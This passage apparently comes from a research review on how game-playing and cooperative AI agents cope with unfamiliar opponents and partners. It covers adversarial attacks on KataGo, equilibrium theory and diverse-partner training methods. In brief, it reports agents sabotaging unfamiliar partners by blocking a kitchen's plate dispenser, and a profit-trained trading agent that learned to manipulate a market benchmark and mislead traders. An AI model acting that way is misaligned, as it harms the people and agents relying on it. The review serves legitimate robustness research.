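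The second defence alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. In each of the nine rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary, starting from an early version that did not yet use rings. This adversary rediscovered the cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits.

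According to the project page on *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary begins that attack by leading KataGo to form several "bamboo joints", pairs of stones two points apart that connect efficiently in normal games. In one game, these had become part of a large ring by move 102. The adversary thus uses habits that help KataGo in other games.

The nine rounds made the attack harder, reducing this adversary's win rate to 4% at 4,096 visits. They also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original 2022 network won 66% of games against the hardened one when both used 4,096 visits.

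People find the different rings about equally easy to handle, but for the network they are many separate problems. Wu lists some of the variations in his comment, including the size of the ring, whether the stones inside can survive, and how many empty points each group has left. These combine into far more cases than anyone can add by hand, and learning some of them does not teach the network enough about the others.

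The third defence changed the network's design. KataGo used a convolutional network, whose layers mostly combine information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local test of safety that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of games to a retrained adversary, even at 65,536 visits. The defender had trained only briefly, so the adversary's total training compute was far larger, but the retraining alone took less compute than training the defender. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, also won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

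Mixing convolutional and transformer layers helps somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) alternates them and significantly reduced the cyclic adversary's average success rate from 70.44%, but Tseng and colleagues note that the network still misjudges some cyclic positions. They consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness, but do not rule out a problem with deep learning in general. The open-source programs all train in much the same way, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is correct.

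### Go programs in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training site lists strong new networks from March and April 2026. AI Sensei, the analysis service that published *Transformers are here*, has since switched to a new KataGo transformer network and says it misreads fewer complicated fights. The ratings on the training site come entirely from games between KataGo networks and, according to the site, may be slightly inflated as a result. They are also a poor test for weaknesses that all the networks share.

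Top players still need a head start against KataGo. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in a match after receiving a two-stone handicap. Shin had five hours of thinking time in the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin avoided fights and protected the early lead, a sensible handicap strategy that is quite unlike the cyclic attack.

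Wu says in the interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, since the examples can always miss some rare combination of features. The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their win rates may not apply to the 2026 networks.

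### Worst-case and average-case shift

Like exploitability, an adversary's win rate measures a worst case. Let q(j) be the share of deployed opponents that follow policy j, and u(j) the ego agent's average return against that policy. Then

average-case return = Σⱼ q(j) · u(j)

worst-case return = the lowest u(j) among all possible opponents

Average-case shift changes q, for example to a new mix of human partners, while worst-case shift replaces the whole mix with the most damaging opponent. Training an adversary searches for that opponent but doesn't show how often the agent will meet one like it.

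KataGo became public in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it widely, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their study. The weaknesses probably had almost no effect on KataGo's results in that period.

That changed once people knew about it. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap. Other people used the attack against several other leading Go programs. In a competitive setting, q depends partly on the ego agent's own weaknesses, because opponents who know of a winning method have a reason to use it.

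People were much better than the trained adversary at using the method against other programs. Without retraining, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those wins are surprising for a player that loses to amateurs, but an attacker who can't adapt to a new victim would lose most games.

More search also gives the defender some protection. The original adversary's win rate fell from 97% when the defender used 4,096 visits per move to 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two larger budgets. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search relies on the same network to choose and judge continuations, so it can miss a danger until it reaches the capture itself. According to Wu, search fixes the gift attack more easily because that mistake becomes apparent within two or three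 moves.

Any imperfect player has some opponent that beats it, so the existence of one is not very informative. Tseng and colleagues propose a more useful standard, human robustness, which an agent fails if a person of ordinary skill, taking over at the right moments without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better. KataGo fails because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. The standard separates blunders like KataGo's from losses that no ordinary player could have prevented.

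Researchers can also search for situations in which an agent plays badly, instead of searching for opponents that beat it. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this for TiZero, a trained agent that plays a football video game. The method sorts starting situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in. It repeatedly alters these situations and keeps those in which TiZero falls furthest short of a reference policy. The saved situations show where TiZero is weak, including some weaknesses that involve the offside rule, and a designer can then consider how likely each situation is in real play.

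### Why equilibrium play would be immune

In two-player zero-sum games, equilibrium play has a worst-case guarantee that would rule out all of these attacks. Suppose π and ρ are the two players' equilibrium policies. Then ρ is a best response to π, because otherwise its player could gain by switching, so no other opponent, however strange, can earn more against π than ρ does. Since one side's gain is the other's loss, π always earns at least what it earns against ρ, which is the value of the game.

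In Go, if the players draw colours at random and there are no ties, the value of the game is a 50% win rate for each player. A program that wins only 2.7% of games against some opponent therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, and possibly more, since another opponent might beat it even more often.

Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games because even the optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity such as driving.

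Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but practical training only approximates them, adjusting a network in small steps using a limited sample of games. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, so some weaknesses are inevitable. Training can also settle in a local equilibrium, where no small change to the policy helps but a large one would. A true equilibrium must withstand any change in the opponent's play, including moves towards positions that the agent would not normally choose when playing itself. Adversaries can find changes that beat the agent because they start from a different policy and train for a long time against a fixed target.

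Self-play can also cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. *GARIP* (2026) tests a method that counters this by keeping the policy close to a running average of its past versions. It measures exploitability by training a new opponent against each frozen agent. The method helped in games where plain self-play cycled. In a game without cycling, agents trained with plain self-play were the hardest to exploit. The new opponent won only 25% of games against them, and they also beat the agents trained with more elaborate methods. But in that experiment the new opponents trained for less time than the agents they attacked, so longer training might have exposed more weaknesses.

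Methods that aim more directly at equilibrium have worked in other large games. Wang and colleagues point to programs that beat professional poker players by minimising regret, the gap between what a player earned and what it could have earned with different choices. A related approach also worked in the board game Stratego. Wang and colleagues also suggest training against a population of different strategies, which could expose the agent to attacks like the cyclic one before an opponent discovers them.

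## Can training with varied partners solve the problem?

An agent that trains with a single partner learns that partner's habits, so the obvious remedy is to train it with many. This reduces the losses from opponent shift, and in some games it removes most of them. But it helps mainly with opponents that vary in the same ways as the training partners, which is why much of the research is about where the variety should come from.

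### Growing a pool of policies

Policy-space response oracles, an algorithm by Lanctot and colleagues, builds its own supply of opponents. ("Oracle" is their word for a policy that has learned an approximate best response.) Each player starts with a pool of one policy, which acts at random, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies in the different players' pools against each other and record the average returns in a table.
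2. Treat the table as a small game in which a move consists of choosing a policy from the pool. Compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy.
3. Train a new policy for each player. In every training game, draw the other players' policies from their mixtures and hold them fixed, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can find an approximate best response.
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

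Suppose both pools in rock-paper-scissors start with "always rock", and step 2 computes an equilibrium. The first new policy is "always paper". With only rock and paper in the pools, the equilibrium is to play paper, so the next new policy is "always scissors". With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no further policy can beat it. The algorithm had to add every pure strategy in the game to reach this equilibrium, which would be infeasible in Go, but Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria in many larger games need relatively few strategies.

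The mixture of policies an agent trains against affects what it learns. If all the weight goes on the newest policy, each new one learns to beat only its predecessor. An equilibrium mixture avoids this, but it gives no weight to policies that a strong opponent would never choose, so the agent gets no practice against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in a pool of K + 1 a probability of at least γ/(K + 1). In a small poker game, agents trained with γ = 0.4 were the hardest to exploit, while those trained with γ = 0.1 were the best at exploiting a fixed opponent.

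Training one policy after another is slow, and with K policies for each of n players the table has Kⁿ entries. A parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 acts at random. Each higher level trains against a mixture of slightly outdated copies of policies from its own level and those below. The mixture is estimated from sampled games instead of a full table.

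On the three laser-tag maps, ten-level hierarchies lost 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0% of their return when playing with strangers, compared with 34.2%, 62.5% and 71.7% for independent learners. (For the middle map, the paper's reported means of 27.00 and 23.45 give a loss of 13.1%, not 8.2%.) Scores with strangers also rose, from 5.71 to 15.90 on the largest map, so the loss did not shrink merely because the agents played worse with familiar partners. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the largest map, three levels reduced the loss to 24.6% and five reduced it to 15.6%.

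The extra variety lowered scores in games that didn't need it. In pathfinding, where there was almost no loss to remove, the hierarchies scored 90 points with their own partners, compared with 109 for independent learners. The test was also fairly easy, because the strangers came from other runs of the same algorithm and had also trained with a broad pool of partners.

### Other-play and the symmetries of a game

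A designer can also try to stop arbitrary conventions from forming. Other-play does this using the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the five-card matching game, for instance, swapping the colours does not change the rewards the players can get. Other-play gives each agent its own random relabelling in every training game. A rule like "always pick green" then stops working, because one agent's green may be the other's purple.

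In symbols, if φ₁ and φ₂ are the relabellings for two players with policies π₁ and π₂, training maximises

J(π) = average over φ₁ and φ₂ of the return when φ₁(π₁) plays with φ₂(π₂)

Forkel and colleagues work this out for their three-action game, where the third action is the safe one. The game's only symmetry, other than leaving everything unchanged, swaps the first two actions. A pair that always chooses the first action therefore earns 2 in half of its relabelled games and loses 2 in the other half, for an average of 0. A pair that always chooses the third action earns 1 under any relabelling, so other-play trains agents to choose it.

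The method assumes that the designer knows the symmetries. Algorithms can learn them, but the results are approximate and may be incomplete. Benintendi and colleagues found an example of incomplete symmetries in Overcooked V2. An earlier study had relabelled only the recipe ingredients, and its agents scored 47 with partners they had not trained with. When Benintendi and colleagues centred each agent's view on the agent instead of on a fixed map, agents trained with the same relabelling scored 117. They think the agents in the original setup had also formed conventions about positions in the kitchen, which relabelling the ingredients could not remove.

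Other-play also assumes that the partner has prepared in a compatible way. If both sides use it, small differences between their programs may not matter, since the 11 working variants that Wolski and colleagues tested all used other-play. But even when every symmetry is known, a game can have several incompatible policies that are all optimal for other-play. Sometimes removing the conventions also leaves nothing to coordinate on. In the five-card game, agents trained with other-play match one time in five, whether they play with strangers or with their own partners.

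The large bonus for random play that Forkel and colleagues used in Hanabi has much the same effect without needing a list of symmetries. They prove that a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the symmetries, in an idealised setting with a table of action probabilities and exact learning steps. After training, the agent always takes its policy's most likely action.

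A guessing game shows where this fails. One player sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and the other must guess, gaining 10 points if right and losing 10 if wrong. The first player can switch a light on or off without losing points, give up 3 points to show the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Partners who share a code can use the light to score 10, but it doesn't help strangers, while showing the pet scores 7 with anyone. A large bonus leads agents to show the pet. If showing it takes 8 points instead of 3, it's still the best choice with a stranger, since it scores 2 and ending the game scores 1. But the first player now ends the game, because during training the second player guesses too randomly for showing the pet to be worth losing 8 points.

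### Partners at several skill levels

Fictitious co-play, a method from 2021, adds partners of different skill levels. The designer runs self-play several times with different random seeds and saves copies of the agents along the way, from clumsy early ones to skilled late ones. The ego agent then trains with all of these frozen copies. The assumption is that unfamiliar partners, including people, differ from each other roughly as training runs and stages of training do. The collection won't include conventions that none of the runs adopted.

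Kang and colleagues tested this method and a related one, maximum-entropy population training, which rewards a population of partners for less predictable behaviour. The table shows each agent's average scores with partners from its own run and from other runs of the same method.

| Game | Fictitious co-play | Maximum-entropy population |
|---|---|---|
| Four destinations | 987 → 236 | 960 → 128 |
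| Cramped Room | 224 → 227 | 203 → 205 |
| Counter Circuit | 103 → 107 | 87 → 83 |
| Coordination Ring | 159 → 166 | 142 → 143 |
| Forced Coordination | 128 → 140 | 38 → 43 |

Fictitious co-play closes the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners in the kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it scores 166 with unfamiliar partners, four times as much as independent PPO. But it scores only 159 with familiar partners, compared with 287 for independent PPO. An agent that has to work with unskilled partners probably settles on a safe strategy that two skilled agents could improve on.

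The game with four destinations is harder because a handful of training runs may cover only a few of the 24 ways to assign them to agents. Both methods still lose more than three quarters of their return in this game.

### Why diversity is hard to define

If separate training runs don't produce enough variety, the designer can reward partners for behaving differently from each other. It is hard to decide which differences should count. For example, a cook that dawdles on the way to the pot takes different actions from one that doesn't, but the ego agent can respond to both in the same way.

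More randomness doesn't necessarily help either. Feng and colleagues consider a population that has learned to play dove in the game of chicken. Saved copies from its past may all be doves too. Making a dove as random as possible gives a partner that yields half the time, but never one that prefers to play hawk. Their method therefore alternates between training stand-in partners to imitate the population's past policies and pushing them away from those policies so that they come to prefer other actions.

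A more demanding definition, based on cross-play, counts two policies as different if each does well with its own partner but they do badly together, as in the left-or-right game. Adversarial diversity trains for this by rewarding a set of agents for scoring highly with their own partners and poorly with each other.

An agent can score poorly with strangers by refusing to cooperate with them. According to *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, agents trained by adversarial diversity in Cramped Room scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with each other. With a stranger, they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve soup. Agents trained with CoMeDi, an earlier method meant to prevent such sabotage, scored 220 and 2 respectively and also blocked the dispenser.

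The experimenters also tested for sabotage in a coin-collecting game by adding a square that takes 0.1 points from both agents for every step either of them spends on it. An agent trying to score has no reason to stand there, but CoMeDi's agents learned to do so when they were paired with unfamiliar partners.

Partners like these are useless for training, even though they look very diverse in a cross-play matrix. When the plates are blocked, the ego agent cannot serve soup whatever it does, so it has nothing to learn.

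### Requiring every partner to be rational

Rational policy gradient prevents sabotage by requiring each training partner's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. A policy π is allowed only if π ∈ BR(π′) for some π′, where BR(π′) is the set of best responses to π′.

A small matrix game in the paper shows the effect, and the left-or-right game works the same way if the second player can also quit. Matching earns a point, a mismatch earns nothing, and quitting costs both players a point. Suppose the second player trains to minimize the first player's score. Without the restriction, it always quits, whatever the first player does. The restriction rules this out because quitting isn't a best response to any partner. The second player can still pick right when the first player picks left, since right is the best response to a partner who picks right. The first player now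 has something to learn, because choosing each side half the time guarantees it an average of 0.5 against every allowed partner.

Checking the restriction directly would be difficult in a large game, so the algorithm gives each agent a helper called a manipulator. The agent trains only to maximize its score when partnered with its manipulator, which keeps it rational. The manipulator pursues the adversarial goal, such as making two agents score poorly together, but it can influence what its agent learns only by changing its own play. To find which changes help, the algorithm simulates the agent's next learning steps and works backwards through them. The manipulators are no longer needed after training.

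In Cramped Room, adversarial diversity with this restriction scored 240 both with familiar partners and in cross-play, even though the manipulators had been trying to lower the cross-play score. The experimenters conclude that this kitchen allows very little real difference in convention, and that the earlier score of 1.25 came from sabotage.

They then trained five pairs of agents this way and tested them with agents trained by other methods. In Forced Coordination, the new agents did almost perfectly with any partner. When their job was to receive the onions, they adapted to whichever way the other cook passed them, while other agents could handle only one way. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they did much better with one another than self-play agents did, though some pairs still worked together poorly.

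The same restriction makes attacks on a finished agent fairer. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent scored 240 when paired with itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The partner walked anticlockwise round the kitchen without sabotaging the game, but the self-play agent had only learned to go clockwise.

Diverse training did not protect agents against every partner of this kind. In a version of the coin game where agents can't see each other's position, agents trained by the restricted form of adversarial diversity scored 0.98 in training but 0.25 against the most damaging rational partner, not much better than self-play agents at 0.16. Agents trained by another method did better, scoring 0.84. That method trains an agent directly against the partners with whom its score falls furthest below another agent's.

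### State blocking

Kang and colleagues vary the training partners by picking a state from earlier games and penalising the partners for getting close to it, so they have to find another way to do the task. The partners still earn the usual reward for completing the task, so they have no incentive to sabotage it. The ego agent plays half its games with these partners and half with copies of itself. It receives the normal rewards and isn't told which state is penalised.

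Some states, such as picking up a plate, are essential, and a partner that avoids one is of little use. The method therefore estimates ΔV, how much blocking a state would reduce the return, and picks a state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β · ΔV). β starts at 0, so every state is equally likely to be picked. As β rises to 1 during training, the method increasingly favours states that partners don't need.

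In the game with four destinations, agents trained this way scored 982 with their own partners and 957 with strangers, while agents trained with fictitious co-play scored 236 with strangers. This method's kitchen scores with strangers, given earlier, were also higher than those of fictitious co-play. Both kinds of partner were necessary in Counter Circuit, where the score with strangers fell from 168 to 38 without the blocked partners and to 69 without the copies.

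The study also tested the agents with 40 people, who played 60-second games with agents from each method in a balanced order, without knowing which was which. State blocking scored highest in all five kitchens, while each of the other methods did well only in some. With state blocking, people and agents also collided less often per delivery, and participants rated the cooperation as smoother. But Kang and colleagues tuned their method's settings for each environment and used the published implementations of the others, which may account for part of the advantage.

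State blocking suits games where a convention shows up as a route or destination. In Hanabi, conventions concern what a hint means, so it's less clear which states to block.

### A trade-off in Exploding Kittens

*ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compared several ways of choosing training opponents in Exploding Kittens, a competitive two-player card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The agents trained in a league, a pool of fixed opponents and saved copies of the learning agent. The league added a new copy every 10,000 games, so copies gradually took over the pool. To counteract this, one method reserved 40% of opponent choices for the fixed opponents. Fixed opponents still made up almost 60% of that method's games at the end of training.

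The best 20 agents then played each other, as well as two language models, a random player and a simple rule-based bot. The table shows win rates against the four other opponents and the average rank among the 20 agents, where 1 is best.

| Training recipe | Language models | Random player | Rule-based bot | Rank among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied fixed opponents, 40% set aside | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
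| Same opponents, nothing set aside | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| Fixed opponents from one algorithm | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

The recipe that did best against all the outsiders ranked near the bottom in the tournament among the trained agents. Across the 20 agents, rank in that tournament was almost uncorrelated with rank against the language models (−0.12), so an agent's record inside the league was little help in predicting how it would do elsewhere.

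Ananda Kumar's explanation is that an agent that mostly plays its own copies learns to beat strong players with a style like its own, while varied fixed opponents prepare it for other styles. This is plausible, but only the language models were unfamiliar opponents, because the random player and the rule-based bot had been among the fixed opponents in training. The language models were also weak, winning 50% and 66% of their games against the random player, and practice against weak opponents may simply have made the agents better at punishing bad play. Also, all three agents from the first recipe came from a single training run.

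The study also illustrates the difficulty of defining diversity, because using different training algorithms did not lead to very different play. In the first two recipes, each network contained six components, each of which began by copying a different teacher. The teachers were the rule-based bot and agents trained by five different algorithms. After league training without the 40% rule, the two components that the network relied on at any moment still preferred the same move in 83% of positions.

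### The limits of one fixed response

Even with a perfect training pool, an agent that can't tell its opponents apart does worse than one that can. If the rock-heavy and scissors-heavy opponents from the first section are equally common, the best it can do is always play rock, which averages 0.125, half of what an agent that could tell them apart would get. Adding more opponents to the pool doesn't close this gap, because one strategy for the whole mixture is still a compromise between the opponents.

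The compromise can lower scores even more in cooperative games. If half of all partners always pick left and half always pick right, an agent that sticks to one side averages 5 points over ten rounds, while one that remembers its partner's first choice and copies it from then on averages 9.5.

Such an agent doesn't need a separate component for identifying partners, though a later section covers methods that have one. If the network has memory and each training partner stays for a whole episode, adapting to the partner raises the agent's return, so ordinary training can produce this behaviour. This may be why agents trained with policy-space response oracles or deep cognitive hierarchies won more from fixed poker opponents than agents trained with a method that aims for equilibrium, even though the equilibrium method's agents were harder to exploit. Lanctot and colleagues presume that their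 agents recognised weak play and adjusted during the episode, but each hand has only two rounds of betting, so the agents had little to observe.

Adaptation is easier to see in the coin game. When two agents trained with rational policy gradient had learned to collect different colours, each began with its own colour before they switched to a matching coin for part of the reward.

The five-card game, in which other-play alone does no better than chance, shows how varied training and adaptation can depend on each other. Benintendi and colleagues gave agents trained with other-play seven steps before the final choice, and showed each agent which cards its partner's network had been attending to. An extra training signal taught the agents to attend to the cards and to the one their partner would focus on next. Agents that had not trained together then matched 82% of the time. When agents could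 not see their partner's attention, they matched only at chance. Agents trained without other-play matched perfectly with their own partners but only at chance with new ones, because they relied on a private convention and did not need to watch the other player.

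## Why does it matter what the other agent wants?

In the left-or-right game, the agent that copied its partner's first choice only needed the partner to pick the same side again, and didn't need to know why the partner picked it. This works as long as the situation stays the same. When it changes, a record of past actions may contain nothing relevant, and it helps to know what the other agent is trying to achieve. An opponent's intent is the goal that explains its past actions and helps predict its later ones.

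### Predicting actions and inferring goals

Suppose a cook in Overcooked has taken the left-hand route to the pot twenty times, and then something blocks it. An observer who predicts from past moves alone will expect the cook to go left again, but one who has inferred that the cook is taking onions to the pot will expect the right-hand route, which the cook has never used.

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people predict behaviour in this way. Its 23 participants watched animated "aliens" cross a simple maze to a marked goal, then judged which of two routes an alien would take from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly made a large detour through the same unmarked square, participants expected it to go there again, even though there was a more direct route. The predictions of a model that inferred a final goal and possibly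 one stop on the way correlated 0.97 with participants' ratings. The predictions of a model that included only the final goal had no correlation with them. Because the aliens were animations, the study measures how people reason but doesn't show how often their predictions come true.

Goals also carry over to new games. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025), simulated players face a series of decisions whose options and payoffs never repeat. A fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, doesn't work here because no option is labelled "cooperate". The paper's agent instead estimates how much each player cares about others' payoffs. It then values another player's payoff in proportion to the probability that the player shares its values.

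In simulated evolution against selfish and altruistic players, this agent became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. With fewer games, selfish players did better, presumably because the agent had too little time to identify them. The agent's list of possible types included every type in the simulation, an advantage that a deployed agent would lack.

Predicting an opponent's behavior from its goal also assumes that it pursues the goal fairly competently. KataGo's goal is to win, so an observer relying on that goal would expect it to save a threatened ring of stones, but its record against the cyclic adversary gives a better prediction. Baker and colleagues' models allow for some random error in each step, but people also make bad plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) points out that much earlier work assumed optimal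 action, which makes it hard to infer a goal from a failed attempt. For example, someone who walks up to a locked door without the key may still want what is behind it. The paper's method assumes that agents plan only part of the way ahead and then plan again.

### Why intent stays uncertain

Any behaviour is consistent with infinitely many goals. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who strays from the direct route home. The person may have wandered, or may have wanted to stop at the market or the post office. An observer who is free to add stops can explain every turn, so a complicated goal always fits the path at least as well as a simple one. To avoid reading too much into small deviations, the observer has to treat simple goals as more likely until a detour is large or keeps recurring.

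An opponent's early actions are especially ambiguous. In Petran and Edelkamp's foraging game, an opponent that steps north could be heading for any piece of food in that direction, or tracking the ego agent if the ego agent is also to the north. By the time the opponent's path makes its goal clear, it may be too late to respond.

The ego agent also can't see all the evidence about what an opponent wants. The opponent may move out of view, and its beliefs are never directly visible. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues illustrate this with two players, Alice and Bob, who can each give up 1 point to give the other 3. If Alice refuses at the start, she is probably selfish. If she refuses after Bob has refused, she may be selfish, she may be treating Bob as he treated her, or she may have made a mistake. To distinguish these explanations, Bob needs to know what Alice thinks of him, which he can only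 infer.

An opponent may also gain by misleading the observer. Players of strategy games may disguise their strategy early on, as He and colleagues note. Reinforcement learning can produce deception without anyone asking for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading agent that was rewarded only for profit and learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about the state of the market.

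Pretending to be friendly has a downside for a hostile agent when agents meet repeatedly, because it has to keep acting friendly. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect their agent to detect a falsely cooperative player once that player has let others down a few times. But detection comes too late if a single betrayal does most of the damage.

### Trust or guard

A small example shows how much these uncertainties can matter. Suppose the ego agent can either trust another agent or guard against it. Trusting pays 5 if the other agent is friendly and −10 if it is hostile. Guarding pays 1 in both cases. If p is the probability that the other agent is friendly, then

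expected payoff of trusting = 5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10

This is more than 1 only if p is above 11/15, or about 73%. The table gives average payoffs for three populations. The last column compares an agent that knows each opponent's type with one that makes the better fixed choice.

| Friendly agents | Always trust | Always guard | Know each agent's type | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
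| 95% | 4.25 | 1 | 4.8 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 60% | −1 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

If 95% of the agents in training are friendly, the ego agent learns to trust and earns 4.25 on average. If only 60% are friendly in deployment, the same policy earns −1, and guarding would have been better. As with the rock-heavy and scissors-heavy opponents, only the mix of behaviours has changed, so adding unfamiliar behaviours to the training pool would not have fixed the policy.

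Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) argue in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* that training on a fixed mix of partners guarantees the best result only for that mix. They instead shift the mix during training towards the partners with whom the agent scores worst. In the example above, this would lead the agent to guard, which guarantees 1 point but gives up 3.25 points per meeting if 95% of opponents are friendly.

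The method was tested on a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 4 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The training partners were nine fixed strategies, including always cooperating and always defecting.

| Training mix | Average, training partners | Worst, training partners | Average, new partners | Worst, new partners |
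|---|---|---|---|---|
| All partners equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| Shifted towards the worst partners | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |

The new partners were 512 variations on the training strategies. The second agent did better with them both on average and in the worst case. But with one of the training partners, it scored 9 points less than the best possible policy would have. Its training had concentrated on the pure defector, so it had not learned what to do when a partner cooperated.

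### When information is worth having

When 80% of the population is friendly, knowing each opponent's type raises the average payoff by 2.2 points per meeting, from 2 to 4.2. Information has value only where it would change the agent's action, so the whole gain comes from the hostile fifth of the population, where the agent now guards and earns 1 instead of losing 10. It would have trusted the friendly agents anyway.

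This also means that a fairly accurate clue can be worthless. Suppose the ego agent can observe a behaviour that identifies either type of opponent correctly 80% of the time. Among 1,000 opponents in the 95% population, the agent would wrongly mark 190 friendly ones as hostile and correctly mark 40 hostile ones. An opponent marked as hostile would still have an 83% chance of being friendly, which is above the 73% threshold, so the agent should trust every opponent whatever the clue shows.

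In the 80% population, the same clue marks 160 friendly and 160 hostile agents as hostile. Guarding against all 320 raises the average payoff from 2 to 3.12.

More training in the first population would therefore not prepare an agent for deployment in the second. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for attending to a clue only if acting on it increases the return. In the first population it does not, so the agent has no incentive to learn a skill that would be worth 1.12 points per meeting after deployment.

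### Why mixed motives are harder

Agents that know they share a goal don't need to ask whether the other is friendly, but they can still fail to coordinate if they have different conventions. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on driving rules, one on a US rule to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other on an Indian rule to pull over to the left. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Neither driver gained anything from blocking the road. If agents that share a goal have time to communicate, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has a reason to lie.

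Such announcements are harder to believe in a mixed-motive setting, where agents' interests partly conflict. Cooperation also depends on what each agent thinks the others will accept. Hammond and colleagues warn that a negotiating agent trained with too narrow a range of counterparts could become catastrophically overconfident in high-stakes negotiations, which may have few precedents in its training data.

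Suppose two agents must agree on how to divide 100 points, and get nothing if they fail. Every counterpart in training accepts 30, so the ego agent learns to offer 30 and keep 70. In deployment, half the counterparts refuse anything below 50. The ego agent now averages 35, while offering 50 to everyone would have earned it 50. It had no evidence from training that offering 30 was risky. Asking the counterparts for their limits would not help much, because a counterpart that would accept 30 has a reason to say it needs 50.

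Hammond and colleagues argue that more capable AI may not solve this problem by default, because bargaining fails when agents have incentives to hide information, even if they communicate well.

Knowing the other side's payoffs is not always enough for cooperation. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that had this knowledge. In one game, two players choose between B and S. If both choose B, one earns 4 and the other earns 1. If both choose S, they earn 2 each, and if they differ, they earn nothing. B gives the larger total and S is more equal, so there is a reasonable case for either.

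Agents trained separately to follow different standards of fairness cooperated much less well than agents with the same standard. In a related coin-collecting game, an agent sometimes mistook its partner's attempts to be fair for cheating and punished them. Predicting a partner's behaviour in such games requires knowing which agreements it considers fair, as well as what it stands to gain.

Stastny and colleagues then gave agents several acceptable standards and had them check whether their standards differed before punishing. Cooperation improved considerably, and coordination broke down only when two agents had no standard in common. But a flexible agent can be exploited, because it gives way to one that insists on the standard it prefers. The researchers consider this trade-off fundamental. Their games are very small and the standards were written by hand, so the results don't show how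 often real negotiators would fail this way.

### The case against inferring goals

Some researchers doubt that an agent needs to represent its opponent's goals. He et al. point out that an agent's aim is to earn the most reward, not to simulate its opponent accurately. The simplest versions of their soccer agents learn only to predict the return from each possible action, using features of the opponent's past behaviour. The better of these averaged 0.675 points a game. When also trained to identify the opponent's mode, it averaged 0.672, so the extra task did not help. However, the opponent used the same two modes in training and testing, so the agent never faced a new situation of the sort where knowing a goal should matter most.

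*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* develops this view by training a representation of the opponent to predict the ego agent's future rewards. This is meant to leave out details of the opponent's behaviour that do not affect those rewards. The paper also argues that the most useful thing to predict depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors it is the opponent's next move, while in chess a player also has to think about positions several moves ahead.

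The trust example partly supports this position. If friendly agents have different goals but trusting any of them yields a return of 5, the ego agent gains nothing by telling those goals apart. It can predict its own returns without spending effort on inferring each agent's exact goal. As long as the game and its payoffs stay the same, predicting returns may well be enough.

A predicted return combines what the opponent will do with how that will affect the ego agent's reward. Suppose the ego agent now loses 2 instead of 10 when it trusts a hostile opponent. An agent that estimates the probability of friendliness can keep its estimate and recalculate the threshold for trusting, which falls from 73% to 43%. If it estimates a 60% chance that an opponent is friendly, it should now trust that opponent. An agent that learned only to predict returns would still predict a loss of 10 from trusting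 a hostile opponent, and would keep guarding until it had enough new experience to correct the prediction.

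## How does an agent infer which type of opponent it faces?

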